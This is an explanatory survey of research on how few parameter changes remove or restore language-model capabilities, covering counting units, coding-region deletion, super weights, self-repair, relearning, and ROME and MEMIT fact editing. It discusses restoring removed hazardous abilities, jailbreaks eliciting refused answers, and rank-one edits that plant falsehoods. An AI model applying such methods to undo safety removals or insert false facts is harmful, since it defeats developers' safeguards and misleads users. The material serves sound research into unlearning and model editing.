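# How few parameters need to change to remove or restore a model capability

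## What is counted when we ask how many parameters a capability takes?

A large language model computes its output from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Researchers have found that changing a very small share of them can destroy an ability, such as writing code, and that training a handful of new numbers can bring out an ability. These findings matter to anyone who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model, or to know whether somebody else could restore it. But the findings are hard to compare because experiments define "few parameters" differently. Some researchers count the weights that an edit changes, while others count the numbers that training could adjust, and the two counts can differ by a factor of two thousand for the same edit.

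### Weights, matrices and training

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as a stack of layers, each of which reads from these vectors, computes something and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the "residual stream". Attention layers move information between tokens' vectors, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns each vector into a score for every possible next token.

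The reading and writing are matrix multiplications, and the matrices hold almost all of the weights. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that computes the "queries" that help determine which earlier tokens the layer draws on. That matrix has 16,777,216 entries, roughly 0.2% of the model's weights.

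Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts all of them on an enormous body of text so that the model predicts each next token better. Later stages adjust the same weights for narrower purposes. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt x with an example answer y and raises the sum of log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), the log-probability that the model π gives to each token of the answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the same log-probabilities, but the model writes the answers itself, and a reward R(y) multiplies each answer's update to the weights. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, only correct answers change the weights.

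Either method can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original matrix W alone and train two thin matrices beside it, so that the model computes with

W' = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank r is often between 1 and 64. Training adjusts r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. Either A or B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add AB to W and discard A and B, which leaves a model of the original shape.

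Hu and colleagues trained 4.7 million numbers this way on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The resulting model scored 73.4% on a test of turning questions into database queries, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning, and did slightly better than full fine-tuning on a test of logical inference between sentences. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and thought that retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a language other than the one used in pretraining.

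### Capabilities, knowledge and dispositions

A parameter count means little without a definition of what it is for a model to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They separate competence from performance. A model may fail a question because of the prompt's wording or the sampling method, and succeed when the tester changes either. Jailbreak prompts, written to get around safety training, draw out answers to requests that the same model normally refuses. A failure or refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Success can also mislead, since a model instructed to reply "57" to everything will get 23 + 34 right.

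*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a definition that is easier to measure, in which a capability is present if the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. Taken together, the two definitions describe a capability as a task that a model can do to a measured standard under at least one way of asking.

Knowledge is narrower than capability. A model that can state the melting point of tin has a piece of knowledge. Working through a chemistry problem takes many such pieces and a way of combining them. A disposition is what the model does by default, and the one that matters most here is refusing certain requests. An edit that stops a model from refusing may leave its capabilities unchanged. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, in *AI Act Documents*, similarly lists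 capabilities separately from "propensities", meaning tendencies.

In practice, experimenters measure capabilities with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Four of them recur in this field:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words; its training set has about 7,500.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions and runs each one against tests.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics, and often serves as a proxy for general ability.
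- WMDP has multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

MMLU and WMDP offer four options per question, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Successfully removing a capability would bring a model's score close to that level, but so would a change that merely stopped the model from choosing sensibly among the options.

### Removal and restoration

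The footprint of a capability is the size, in a stated unit, of the smallest known change to a model that removes or restores it. Removing and restoring need separate footprints.

A capability such as programming depends on many steps of computation, and breaking one of them may stop the whole. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) reports that zeroing a selected 0.5% of the weights reduced HumanEval scores to zero in three models, while zeroing an equal number of weights of similar magnitude did not. Giving the ability to a model that never had it would require supplying every step, including those the deletion left intact, so this result does not show that 0.5% of the weights contain everything a model needs to write code. Removal must also leave the rest of the model working, a condition that restoration often lacks. Damaging the whole model would also remove programming,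 so a removal count is meaningful only alongside scores on unrelated tasks.

Restoring a capability can also take a smaller change than removing it. Someone who has kept the original weights can put them back, so undoing an edit never takes more changed weights, or a higher rank, than the edit itself. Often a smaller change is enough, because the edit blocked one way of using the underlying mechanism but left the mechanism in place. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which can be elicited by prompting or steering (adding a vector to the model's internal state), from absent ones, which need explicit training. A latent capability should have a small restoration footprint, but it is less clear whether a small footprint proves that the capability was latent.

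### Four units of counting

The most literal unit is the number of weights that differ between the model before and after the change. Pruning studies use this count because they set chosen weights permanently to zero. The count depends somewhat on how precisely the weights are stored. Llama-3.1-8B comes in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, as *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) records in its table of model settings. In that format, a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's value is lost to rounding.

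The rank of a change measures how much structure it has, regardless of how many entries it touches. A column vector times a row vector gives a full matrix of rank one, and the rank of any change is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. *No More, No Less* (2026), which describes a method for limiting what a model can do by cutting rank, cautions that there is no reason to believe a single rank matches a particular capability, and that cutting the rank at one layer may not remove a capability entirely.

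A third count, the numbers trained, includes only those the optimiser could adjust. LoRA papers report this figure, which can be large even when the rank is tiny. Morris and colleagues note that rank-one LoRA on Llama 3 8B trains about 3 million numbers, because every layer has several matrices and each matrix needs its own pair of vectors.

The last unit is bits: how long a message would have to be to tell someone who already has the model exactly what to change. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this precise. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

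C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, given θ, scores at least δ on T.

The program may contain new weights, training examples or a prompt, so all three kinds of adaptation can be measured on one scale. The result can be very different from a count of changed weights. SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, has about 3 billion weights, and the largest training set, for GSM8K, takes up about 30 million bits, or under 4 MB. Full fine-tuning on that data can change every weight, but the data and a short training script would specify the whole change in about a hundredth of a bit per weight.

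### One matrix, counted four ways

A rank-one update to the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from Llama 3 8B has the form uvᵀ, where u is a column of 4,096 numbers and vᵀ is a row of 4,096. The entry in row i and column j changes by uᵢ × vⱼ, so if no element of u or v is zero, all 16,777,216 entries change. But the 8,192 numbers in u and v determine the whole update, and at the matrix's precision of 16 bits per number, they take up 16 KB.

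If someone changes only 1,000 chosen entries, the message must contain the 1,000 new values and their positions. Each value takes 16 bits, and each position takes 24 bits because there are 16,777,216, or 2^24, possible positions. The total is 1,000 × (16 + 24) = 40,000 bits, or 5 KB. If the edit only sets entries to zero, the message needs only the positions, which take 3 KB.

Which edit is smaller depends on the unit. The rank-one update changes nearly 17,000 times as many weights as the 1,000-entry edit, but it takes only about three times as many bits. The 1,000-entry edit may also have a far higher rank. If no two of its entries share a row or column, its rank is 1,000.

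Deleting a direction is another change of this kind. A direction is a fixed vector in the model's internal state along which some property varies, and researchers often want to stop a matrix from writing anything along it. Let r be a column vector of length one that points in that direction. For an input x, the matrix writes y = Wx. The part of y that lies along r is r(rᵀy), and subtracting it gives

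y' = Wx − r(rᵀWx) = (W − r(rᵀW))x.

The edited matrix is W' = W − r(rᵀW). Since r is a column and rᵀW is a row, the change has rank one. It also takes fewer numbers to specify than an arbitrary rank-one update, because anyone who has W can compute the row from r. The 4,096 numbers in r, which take up 8 KB, are enough to specify it.

| Change to the matrix | Weights changed | Rank | Numbers trained or chosen | Size of the message |
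|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted new values | up to 16,777,216 | up to 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 32 MB |
| Rank-one update | up to 16,777,216 | 1 | 8,192 | 16 KB |
| Deletion of one direction | up to 16,777,216 | 1 | 4,096 | 8 KB |
| New values for 1,000 entries | 1,000 | up to 1,000 | 1,000, plus positions | 5 KB |
| Zeros for 1,000 entries | 1,000 | up to 1,000 | positions only | 3 KB |

If r points along the first coordinate axis, the deletion sets the first row of W to zero, which changes 4,096 weights. If r is tilted slightly, every row changes. This is a weakness of counting weights, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same. Such a rotation can turn an edit of 4,096 weights into an edit of 16.8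 million, while the rank stays at one. One such deletion also has a limited effect. The same paper notes that information in the stream persists until some layer actively removes it, so stopping W from writing along r doesn't remove what other layers write there.

### Upper bounds, and the price of finding them

If changing 1,000 weights destroys a capability, then 1,000 changes are enough, but 900 might be too. We can't check every alternative, because the number of ways to pick 1,000 entries from this one matrix has more than 4,600 digits. For counts in bits, Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that no algorithm can compute their measure in general, and they present their own figures as upper bounds. The 5 KB figure above is also an upper bound. The order of the 1,000 positions carries no information, so a code that leaves it out shortens the message to just under 4 KB.

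Every measured footprint is an upper bound on the true minimum. If one capability has a known footprint of 1,000 weights and another has one of 10,000, the second may require changing more weights, or people may have searched less thoroughly for a smaller set. Similarly, failed attempts to restore a capability with a small change don't show that no such change exists.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to the computing resources needed to find it. Hu and colleagues cut the file for an adapted GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB, but the training still needed 350 GB of GPU memory. Morris and colleagues raised a 7-billion-weight model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers (26 bytes), but the training went through the 7,500 problems three times with four sampled answers to each, or about 90,000 worked solutions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately leave these resources out of their bit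 counts, which measure only the finished program. For a developer worried about misuse, the difficulty of finding a change protects a model only until someone publishes that change, because others with the same weights then need only the file.

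## How few weights must be deleted to destroy a capability?

Deleting about 24 million weights from Llama-3.1-8B, a third of one per cent of those in its layers, takes it from solving most of the HumanEval programming problems to solving none. It still works as a language model, but it is damaged. In some other models, deleting a single weight ruins nearly everything the model does, so this doesn't show how few weights must be deleted to remove one particular capability. The hard part of these experiments is telling selective damage from general damage.

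### Ranking the weights

To find the weights that matter for a task, one could delete each in turn and measure the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the task's text badly. That would take billions of measurements, so researchers estimate the result from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss L changes as a weight θᵢ changes slightly. Setting θᵢ to zero changes it by −θᵢ, so the loss should change by about

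−θᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 therefore gets the same score as a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.5, although the first weight is fifty times as large.

*Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, which reported the 0.5% result for HumanEval, builds its ranking from this estimate. For a body of text divided into domains d, the importance of weight i is

Iᵢ = Σ_d | θᵢ × Σ_{x in d} ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ |.

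For code, each domain is one of ten programming languages. The researchers left out Python because HumanEval is in Python. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a weight can also score high when deleting it would lower the loss. The estimate is also for one small change and may be very inaccurate when millions of weights are set to zero together.

Many weights that matter for code matter for all text. The researchers therefore computed a second ranking on Wikipedia articles in six languages and defined the coding region as

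R = (top k of weights for code) minus (top k of weights for general text).

With k = 0.5%, the region can contain at most about 35 million weights, since Llama-3.1-8B has about 7 billion in its transformer layers. The counts in the paper's breakdown add up to 23.7 million, so about a third of the top-ranked code weights were also top-ranked for Wikipedia and were subtracted. A list of the remaining weights' positions would fit in about 29 MB.

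For comparison, the researchers deleted a control set of weights from each model. It matched the region's number of weights in each matrix and had a similar spread of magnitudes, but the two sets did not overlap. Without this control, a fall in the coding score might only mean that deleting that many weights, or weights that large, damages the model.

### What the deletion removed

The three models that scored zero on HumanEval at k = 0.5% were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. The full results for Llama-3.1-8B show how the damage grew. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a passage. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

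| Weights deleted | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| Coding region, k = 0.1% | 28.7 | 40.5 | 71.8 | 15.48 |
| Coding region, k = 0.25% | 3.7 | 47.5 | 71.0 | 13.78 |
| Coding region, k = 0.5% | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| Coding region, k = 1% | 0.0 | 13.5 | 65.6 | 15.95 |
| Control, k = 0.5% | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Control, k = 1% | 47.0 | 62.5 | 75.8 | 10.61 |

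The control, which deleted equally many weights of similar size, lowered the HumanEval score by only three points, which rules out the simplest explanations. But the deletion that took HumanEval to zero also removed more than three quarters of the model's score on grade-school mathematics and nearly doubled its perplexity. The researchers call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive", which seems right for this model. The damage was more specific to coding in Mistral-7B. Perplexity rose by only a quarter, from 6.26 to 7.84, and although the grade-school mathematics score (GSM8K) fell from 54.0 to 32.0, the control alone lowered it to 39.0.

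General damage might explain the loss of coding. The control matches the region in the number and size of the weights, but it harms the model's prediction of ordinary text much less, so it doesn't rule this out. A model that had become slightly worse at everything might well fail HumanEval and GSM8K first, because one wrong token can break a program or a calculation, whereas HellaSwag only requires the model to prefer one ending to three others.

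The table has some evidence against this explanation. Deleting the smallest region raised perplexity to 15.48, slightly higher than at k = 0.5%, yet the model still solved 28.7% of the programming problems. Deleting a larger region removed the rest of its coding ability without raising perplexity further. Deleting weights that were ranked without using any Python also removed the ability to write Python, which is further evidence for a coding region. A stronger control would be to delete a region ranked for another skill, such as translation, and large enough that deleting it raises perplexity by the same amount.

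### The region after compression and fine-tuning

Developers often change a model before releasing it, such as by pruning it or storing its weights less precisely (quantization). The same researchers tested whether a region found before such a change would still be an effective target afterward. They modified each of the three models with three kinds of 4-bit quantization and three kinds of pruning that each zeroed 30% of the weights. They also ran a LoRA comparison, finding the region in a fully fine-tuned model and deleting it from a LoRA model trained on the same 500 examples. The comparisons covered 21 pairs of models in total.

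Deleting the old region brought the HumanEval score to zero or close to it in all 21 pairs, while the matched controls kept at least 60.9% of the score. But repeating the ranking on the changed model often gave different weights. The new region contained 22% to 73% of the old one, with a median of about 60%. Sampling noise can't explain this difference, because repeating the ranking on an unchanged model with different text samples recovered at least 92.7% of the region on average.

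To see which weights did the work, they then separately deleted the weights that both rankings had picked, those that only the old one had picked, and those that only the new one had picked. The shared weights did the most damage in 20 of the 21 pairs, although deleting them alone took HumanEval all the way to zero in only four. One of the four was a pruned Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting 14.8 million shared weights from it, about 0.2% of those in its layers, removed all its coding ability, while GSM8K fell from 79.0 to 58.0 and perplexity rose from 8.8 to 11.6. That is a smaller deletion than the original 23.7 million and does less collateral damage, which suggests that the original region contained many weights that didn't need to go. (The pruned model had of course already lost 30% of its weights.)

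The exception was another pruned copy of Llama-3.1-8B, in which the two regions overlapped least. Deleting the shared weights did the least damage there, and deleting those picked only by the new ranking did the most, cutting the HumanEval score from 53.0 to 6.1. So deleting any one of several quite different sets of weights is enough to stop a model from coding, and a ranking finds one of them.

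### Deleting neurons

Earlier work deleted larger units. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed whole neurons, the individual outputs of a layer's hidden stage, by zeroing every weight into and out of them. They scored each neuron n by comparing its activity on a forget set, the data whose skill the model was meant to lose, with its activity on a retain set:

Score(n) = importance on forget set / (importance on retain set + ε),

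where importance is the average absolute activation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the highest-scoring 2% of the neurons in the feed-forward (MLP) layers, recomputed the scores, and repeated this fifty times. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, one such step deletes about 86 million weights, more than three times the coding region in Llama-3.1-8B.

Pochinkov and Schoots found a trade-off with no sharp threshold. In OPT-6.7B, code accuracy fell by about 35% when accuracy on general text fell by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Accuracy here meant predicting the next token of existing code, which is easier than writing a program that passes tests, so a model could lose all practical programming ability well before this measure reached zero. They left open whether they had removed knowledge of programming or only the ability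 to handle text formatted like code.

They also found that how easily a skill can be separated from others depends on how the model was trained. Code was easier to separate from general text in the OPT models, which were trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), than in the Pythia models, which were not. This surprised them because they had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

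### Removing a capability with a low-rank change

A capability may not line up with individual weights or neurons at all. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, looked for a change that was small in rank instead. They trained rank-2 LoRA adapters on Llama-3.2-1B to shrink the gap

log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

until the model could no longer tell the two apart. A second term in the training objective penalised the adapters for having any effect on general text, and two more kept their entries small and sparse. Rank-2 adapters on every matrix in the layers of this model have about 1.4 million numbers, and Fu and colleagues kept only the ten most important components for each task. By a count of changed weights, though, this edit is not especially small.

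| Capability targeted | Accuracy lost | Perplexity (11.1 before) | Average score on 24 tasks (0.50 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 11.2 | 0.47 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.20 | 11.1 | 0.48 |

Indirect object identification means completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to ...". The side effects are much milder than those of deleting the coding region. They are also milder than those of older methods for locating a skill. Fu and colleagues tested these methods by adding noise to the ten components that each ranked highest. Doing this with causal tracing cut accuracy on indirect objects by 0.38, but it also raised perplexity to 104 and left the model with an average score of 0.04.

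The removal is also much less complete. Accuracy is how often the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50, and a model with a perfect score would have to lose 0.50 to fall to the level of guessing. Most of these drops are less than 0.25. The figures are also rough, because each task has 200 to 400 examples and only a tenth of them are used for testing, so one example changes accuracy by 0.025 to 0.05.

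Fu and colleagues tried ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that higher ranks generally removed less. They take this as support for the view that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces, but that inference is doubtful because a rank-8 adapter can represent every change that a rank-2 adapter can. The best rank-8 edit must therefore be at least as good as the best rank-2 edit. On common sense, the rank-2 edit lowered the model's score by 0.21 and the rank-8 edit by only 0.03, which means that training failed to find a good rank-8 edit. Fu and colleagues do say that rank 2 is not necessarily minimal.

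*No More, No Less* cuts the rank of the model's own matrices, and the cut is reversible. Its method rewrites a matrix W as a product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, and then uses only the first g of them:

W(g) = (column 1 of B)(row 1 of A) + ... + (column g of B)(row g of A).

The operator of the model can lower g for one request and raise it again for the next. Cutting an ordinary model this way ruins it, so the researchers first trained the factors at full rank and at randomly chosen lower ranks together. In a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, most cuts to a single layer barely affected scores on MMLU subjects, but a few hurt particular subjects. Combining cuts suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology, while scores on other subjects held up. Many different combinations worked, much as several different sets of weights could stop Llama from coding. This method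 limits what users of a hosted model can reach, since the full matrices are still there. The researchers warn that clever prompting or further training might recover the suppressed skills.

### Breaking the whole model with one weight

The smallest deletions on record destroy far more than one skill. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports single weights, called super weights, whose removal raises perplexity a thousandfold and reduces scores on multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing. Llama-7B has one super weight, and deleting thousands of its other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does little harm.

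Apple, where the researchers worked, explains the mechanism in a summary of the research. The super weight sits in an early MLP layer, in the matrix that writes the layer's output back to the residual stream. It produces one enormous value there, which persists through all later layers whatever the prompt. That value makes stopwords (common words such as "the") less likely as the next token. Deleting the super weight makes stopwords much more likely and content words improbable.

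The weight is as essential to answering questions about history as it is to programming. Deleting it therefore stops the model from programming without showing where that ability is stored.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the deletions in five models, using the published positions. Removing one weight from Mistral-7B cut its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%. Removing two from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Multiple-choice scores can evidently stay fairly high after damage that makes a model useless for writing, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on HellaSwag to test which abilities remain after a deletion.

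Subramanian and colleagues deleted the weights of largest magnitude in five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B, without effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but their search may have missed them, because Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in the model's activity, not for large weights. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found similar fragility in all 21 models they tested, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. Switching off four neurons in that model raised perplexity from about 18 to 1.6 million. In a 72-billion-weight model, it was enough to switch off three neurons out of 1.1 billion, by their count.

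A model can collapse suddenly as neurons are deleted. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-weight model for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron switched off, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three. The number of neurons that must be deleted varies between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core (2025)* reports that LLaVA-1.5-7b, which takes images as well as text, collapses after losing five neurons, while the similar InstructBLIP collapses only after losing at least 1,200. Some models divide their layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. Deleting three of the 6,144 experts in one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, makes its output repetitive and uninformative, according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*.

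Training super weights should be an efficient way to improve a model if those weights store its skills. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1B. Training only the 4,096 top-ranked weights lowered its ARC-Easy score from 60.65% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised the score to 64.18%, though they ran that comparison only once. OLMo-1B has only two known super weights, so nearly all of the top-ranked weights are merely large. Still, the experiment shows that the weights whose removal does the most damage may be the worst ones to train.

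### When other parts compensate

Deleting part of a model can also have less effect than that part's contribution would suggest, because other parts can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that, in factual recall, knocking out one attention layer caused another to contribute more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing with single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They measured how much a head directly raises the score of the correct next token, replaced the head's output with what it produces on unrelated text, and checked how far the score fell. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3.

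The repair is partial and erratic. For the same head, it may restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head's original contribution on another, so that the model does better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what is left.

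If a skill survives the deletion of a part, that is poor evidence that the part is unimportant, because a backup may have taken over. Rankings based on scores computed one weight at a time on the intact model also miss parts that become important only after others are deleted. This is one reason Pochinkov and Schoots recomputed their scores after every step. When a deletion removes one skill and leaves the others intact, we learn that the model, otherwise unchanged, needed those weights for the skill, but not that they hold all of it.

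Further training can restore a deleted capability even when the remaining neurons do not compensate immediately. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They then zeroed the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, and its F1 score (a combined measure of missed names and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score was back up to 0.915. Other neurons, often in earlier layers, had come to represent place names, and many of them had previously responded to related words.

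The quick recovery is less striking because the original training took only three passes through the same data. Lo and colleagues gave the model everything it needed to relearn the task, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge survived the deletion and how much the model learned again. The selection of neurons is also questionable. In DistilGPT2, another small model, deleting the same number of neurons at random did more harm than deleting the ones associated with place names, although recovery was slower.

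How well a removal lasts also depends on how researchers chose which components to edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* compares edits to components selected using different localization methods and reports a stark difference in robustness.

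## Can a fact be changed or deleted with a rank-one edit?

A rank-one change to one matrix can make a language model output a chosen falsehood, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, even when someone rewords the question. Deleting the true fact is much harder. In several experiments, researchers recovered the original answer from an edited model without changing its weights again.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

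Most work on editing facts targets the feed-forward (MLP) layers. Such a layer multiplies a token's vector x by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to get a longer vector k, and multiplies k by a second matrix W:

k = σ(W_in x), output = Wk.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likens a feed-forward layer to a lookup. Each hidden neuron has a key, which responds to a pattern in the text, and a value, which raises the probability of tokens that tend to follow that pattern. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded.

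If that is right, a fact might be stored in a handful of neurons. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) describes a search for such neurons and reports that suppressing their activity weakened the model's expression of the matching fact, while amplifying it strengthened that expression. However, rewriting the neurons' values was a poor way to change facts, as the comparison below shows.

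In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead treat the whole matrix W as the memory. A key is the entire vector k, which encodes a subject such as the Space Needle, and the value is the output Wk, which carries the information retrieved about that subject.

They used causal tracing to choose where to edit. This method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, random noise added to the subject's tokens makes the model likely to get the answer wrong. The third repeats the noisy run but puts back one internal vector from the normal run, to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

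The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points. At the same token, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model's middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

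### Deriving the edit

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps.

The first step computes the key, k, by running the model on several short texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the hidden vectors at the name's last token in the chosen layer.

The second step finds the new value, before any weights change. Gradient descent searches for an output vector v that, if the layer produced it, would make the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to the originals, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

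The third changes W so that it maps k to v and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use, and let C = KKᵀ, which records how heavily the model uses each direction among its keys. A change Δ alters the outputs for the existing keys by ΔK, so the task is to

minimise ‖ΔK‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), subject to (W + Δ)k = v.

Introducing a column Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each row of the constraint, and setting the derivative to zero gives

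ΔC = Λkᵀ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

The constraint requires Δk = v − Wk, which fixes Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The edited matrix is therefore

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The change has rank one because its numerator is a column times a row and its denominator is a single number. Computing it requires C but not a list of the keys the model uses, which nobody has. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 hidden vectors computed on Wikipedia text.

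The formula also predicts the side effects. For any other key k′, the output moves by the same vector v − Wk, multiplied by

(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Suppose keys have two coordinates, C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the edited key is (1, 1). The key (1, 0), in the heavily used direction, receives about 1% of the change, and (0, 1) receives about 99%. Without the weighting by C, each would receive half. The edit therefore mostly affects keys in the less used direction, but it will still affect a subject whose key resembles the edited one.

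In GPT-2 XL, each token's vector has 1,600 numbers and k has 6,400, the fourfold widening that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives as typical. W therefore has 10.24 million entries, about 0.7% of the model's weights. The edit can change all of them, but it can be specified with 8,000 numbers, 1,600 for v and 6,400 for the row. Someone who has the model and C can recompute the row from the subject's name and needs only v. Someone who also has the editing program needs little more than the sentence to insert.

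### The original tests

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. To test whether the edit generalises, they repeat the comparison on reworded prompts. To test specificity, they use similar subjects for which the original answer is still correct, and check that the model still gives that answer the higher probability. The figures below are percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements.

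| Method | Edit succeeds | Succeeds when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Rewriting knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one matrix | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one matrix, with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning here adjusts a matrix of the same shape as the one ROME edits, so ROME's advantage comes from choosing a better change, not from changing fewer weights.

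Some edits also changed what the model wrote about related facts. After an edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island's surroundings as including Loch Lomond. Other edits damaged the model's existing information about the subject. After an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

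Later tests were harder to pass. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual scoring with a more realistic evaluation on the QAEdit question dataset. Single ROME edits to Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 95.5% of the time under the usual scoring and 58.5% under the more realistic evaluation.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of V₁ the new values, the change to one matrix is

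Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where C now includes a factor that sets how much weight the old associations get against the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue the same objective, except that ROME forces the new pair to fit exactly and MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise. The rank of the change can be as high as the number of facts, up to the limit set by the matrix.

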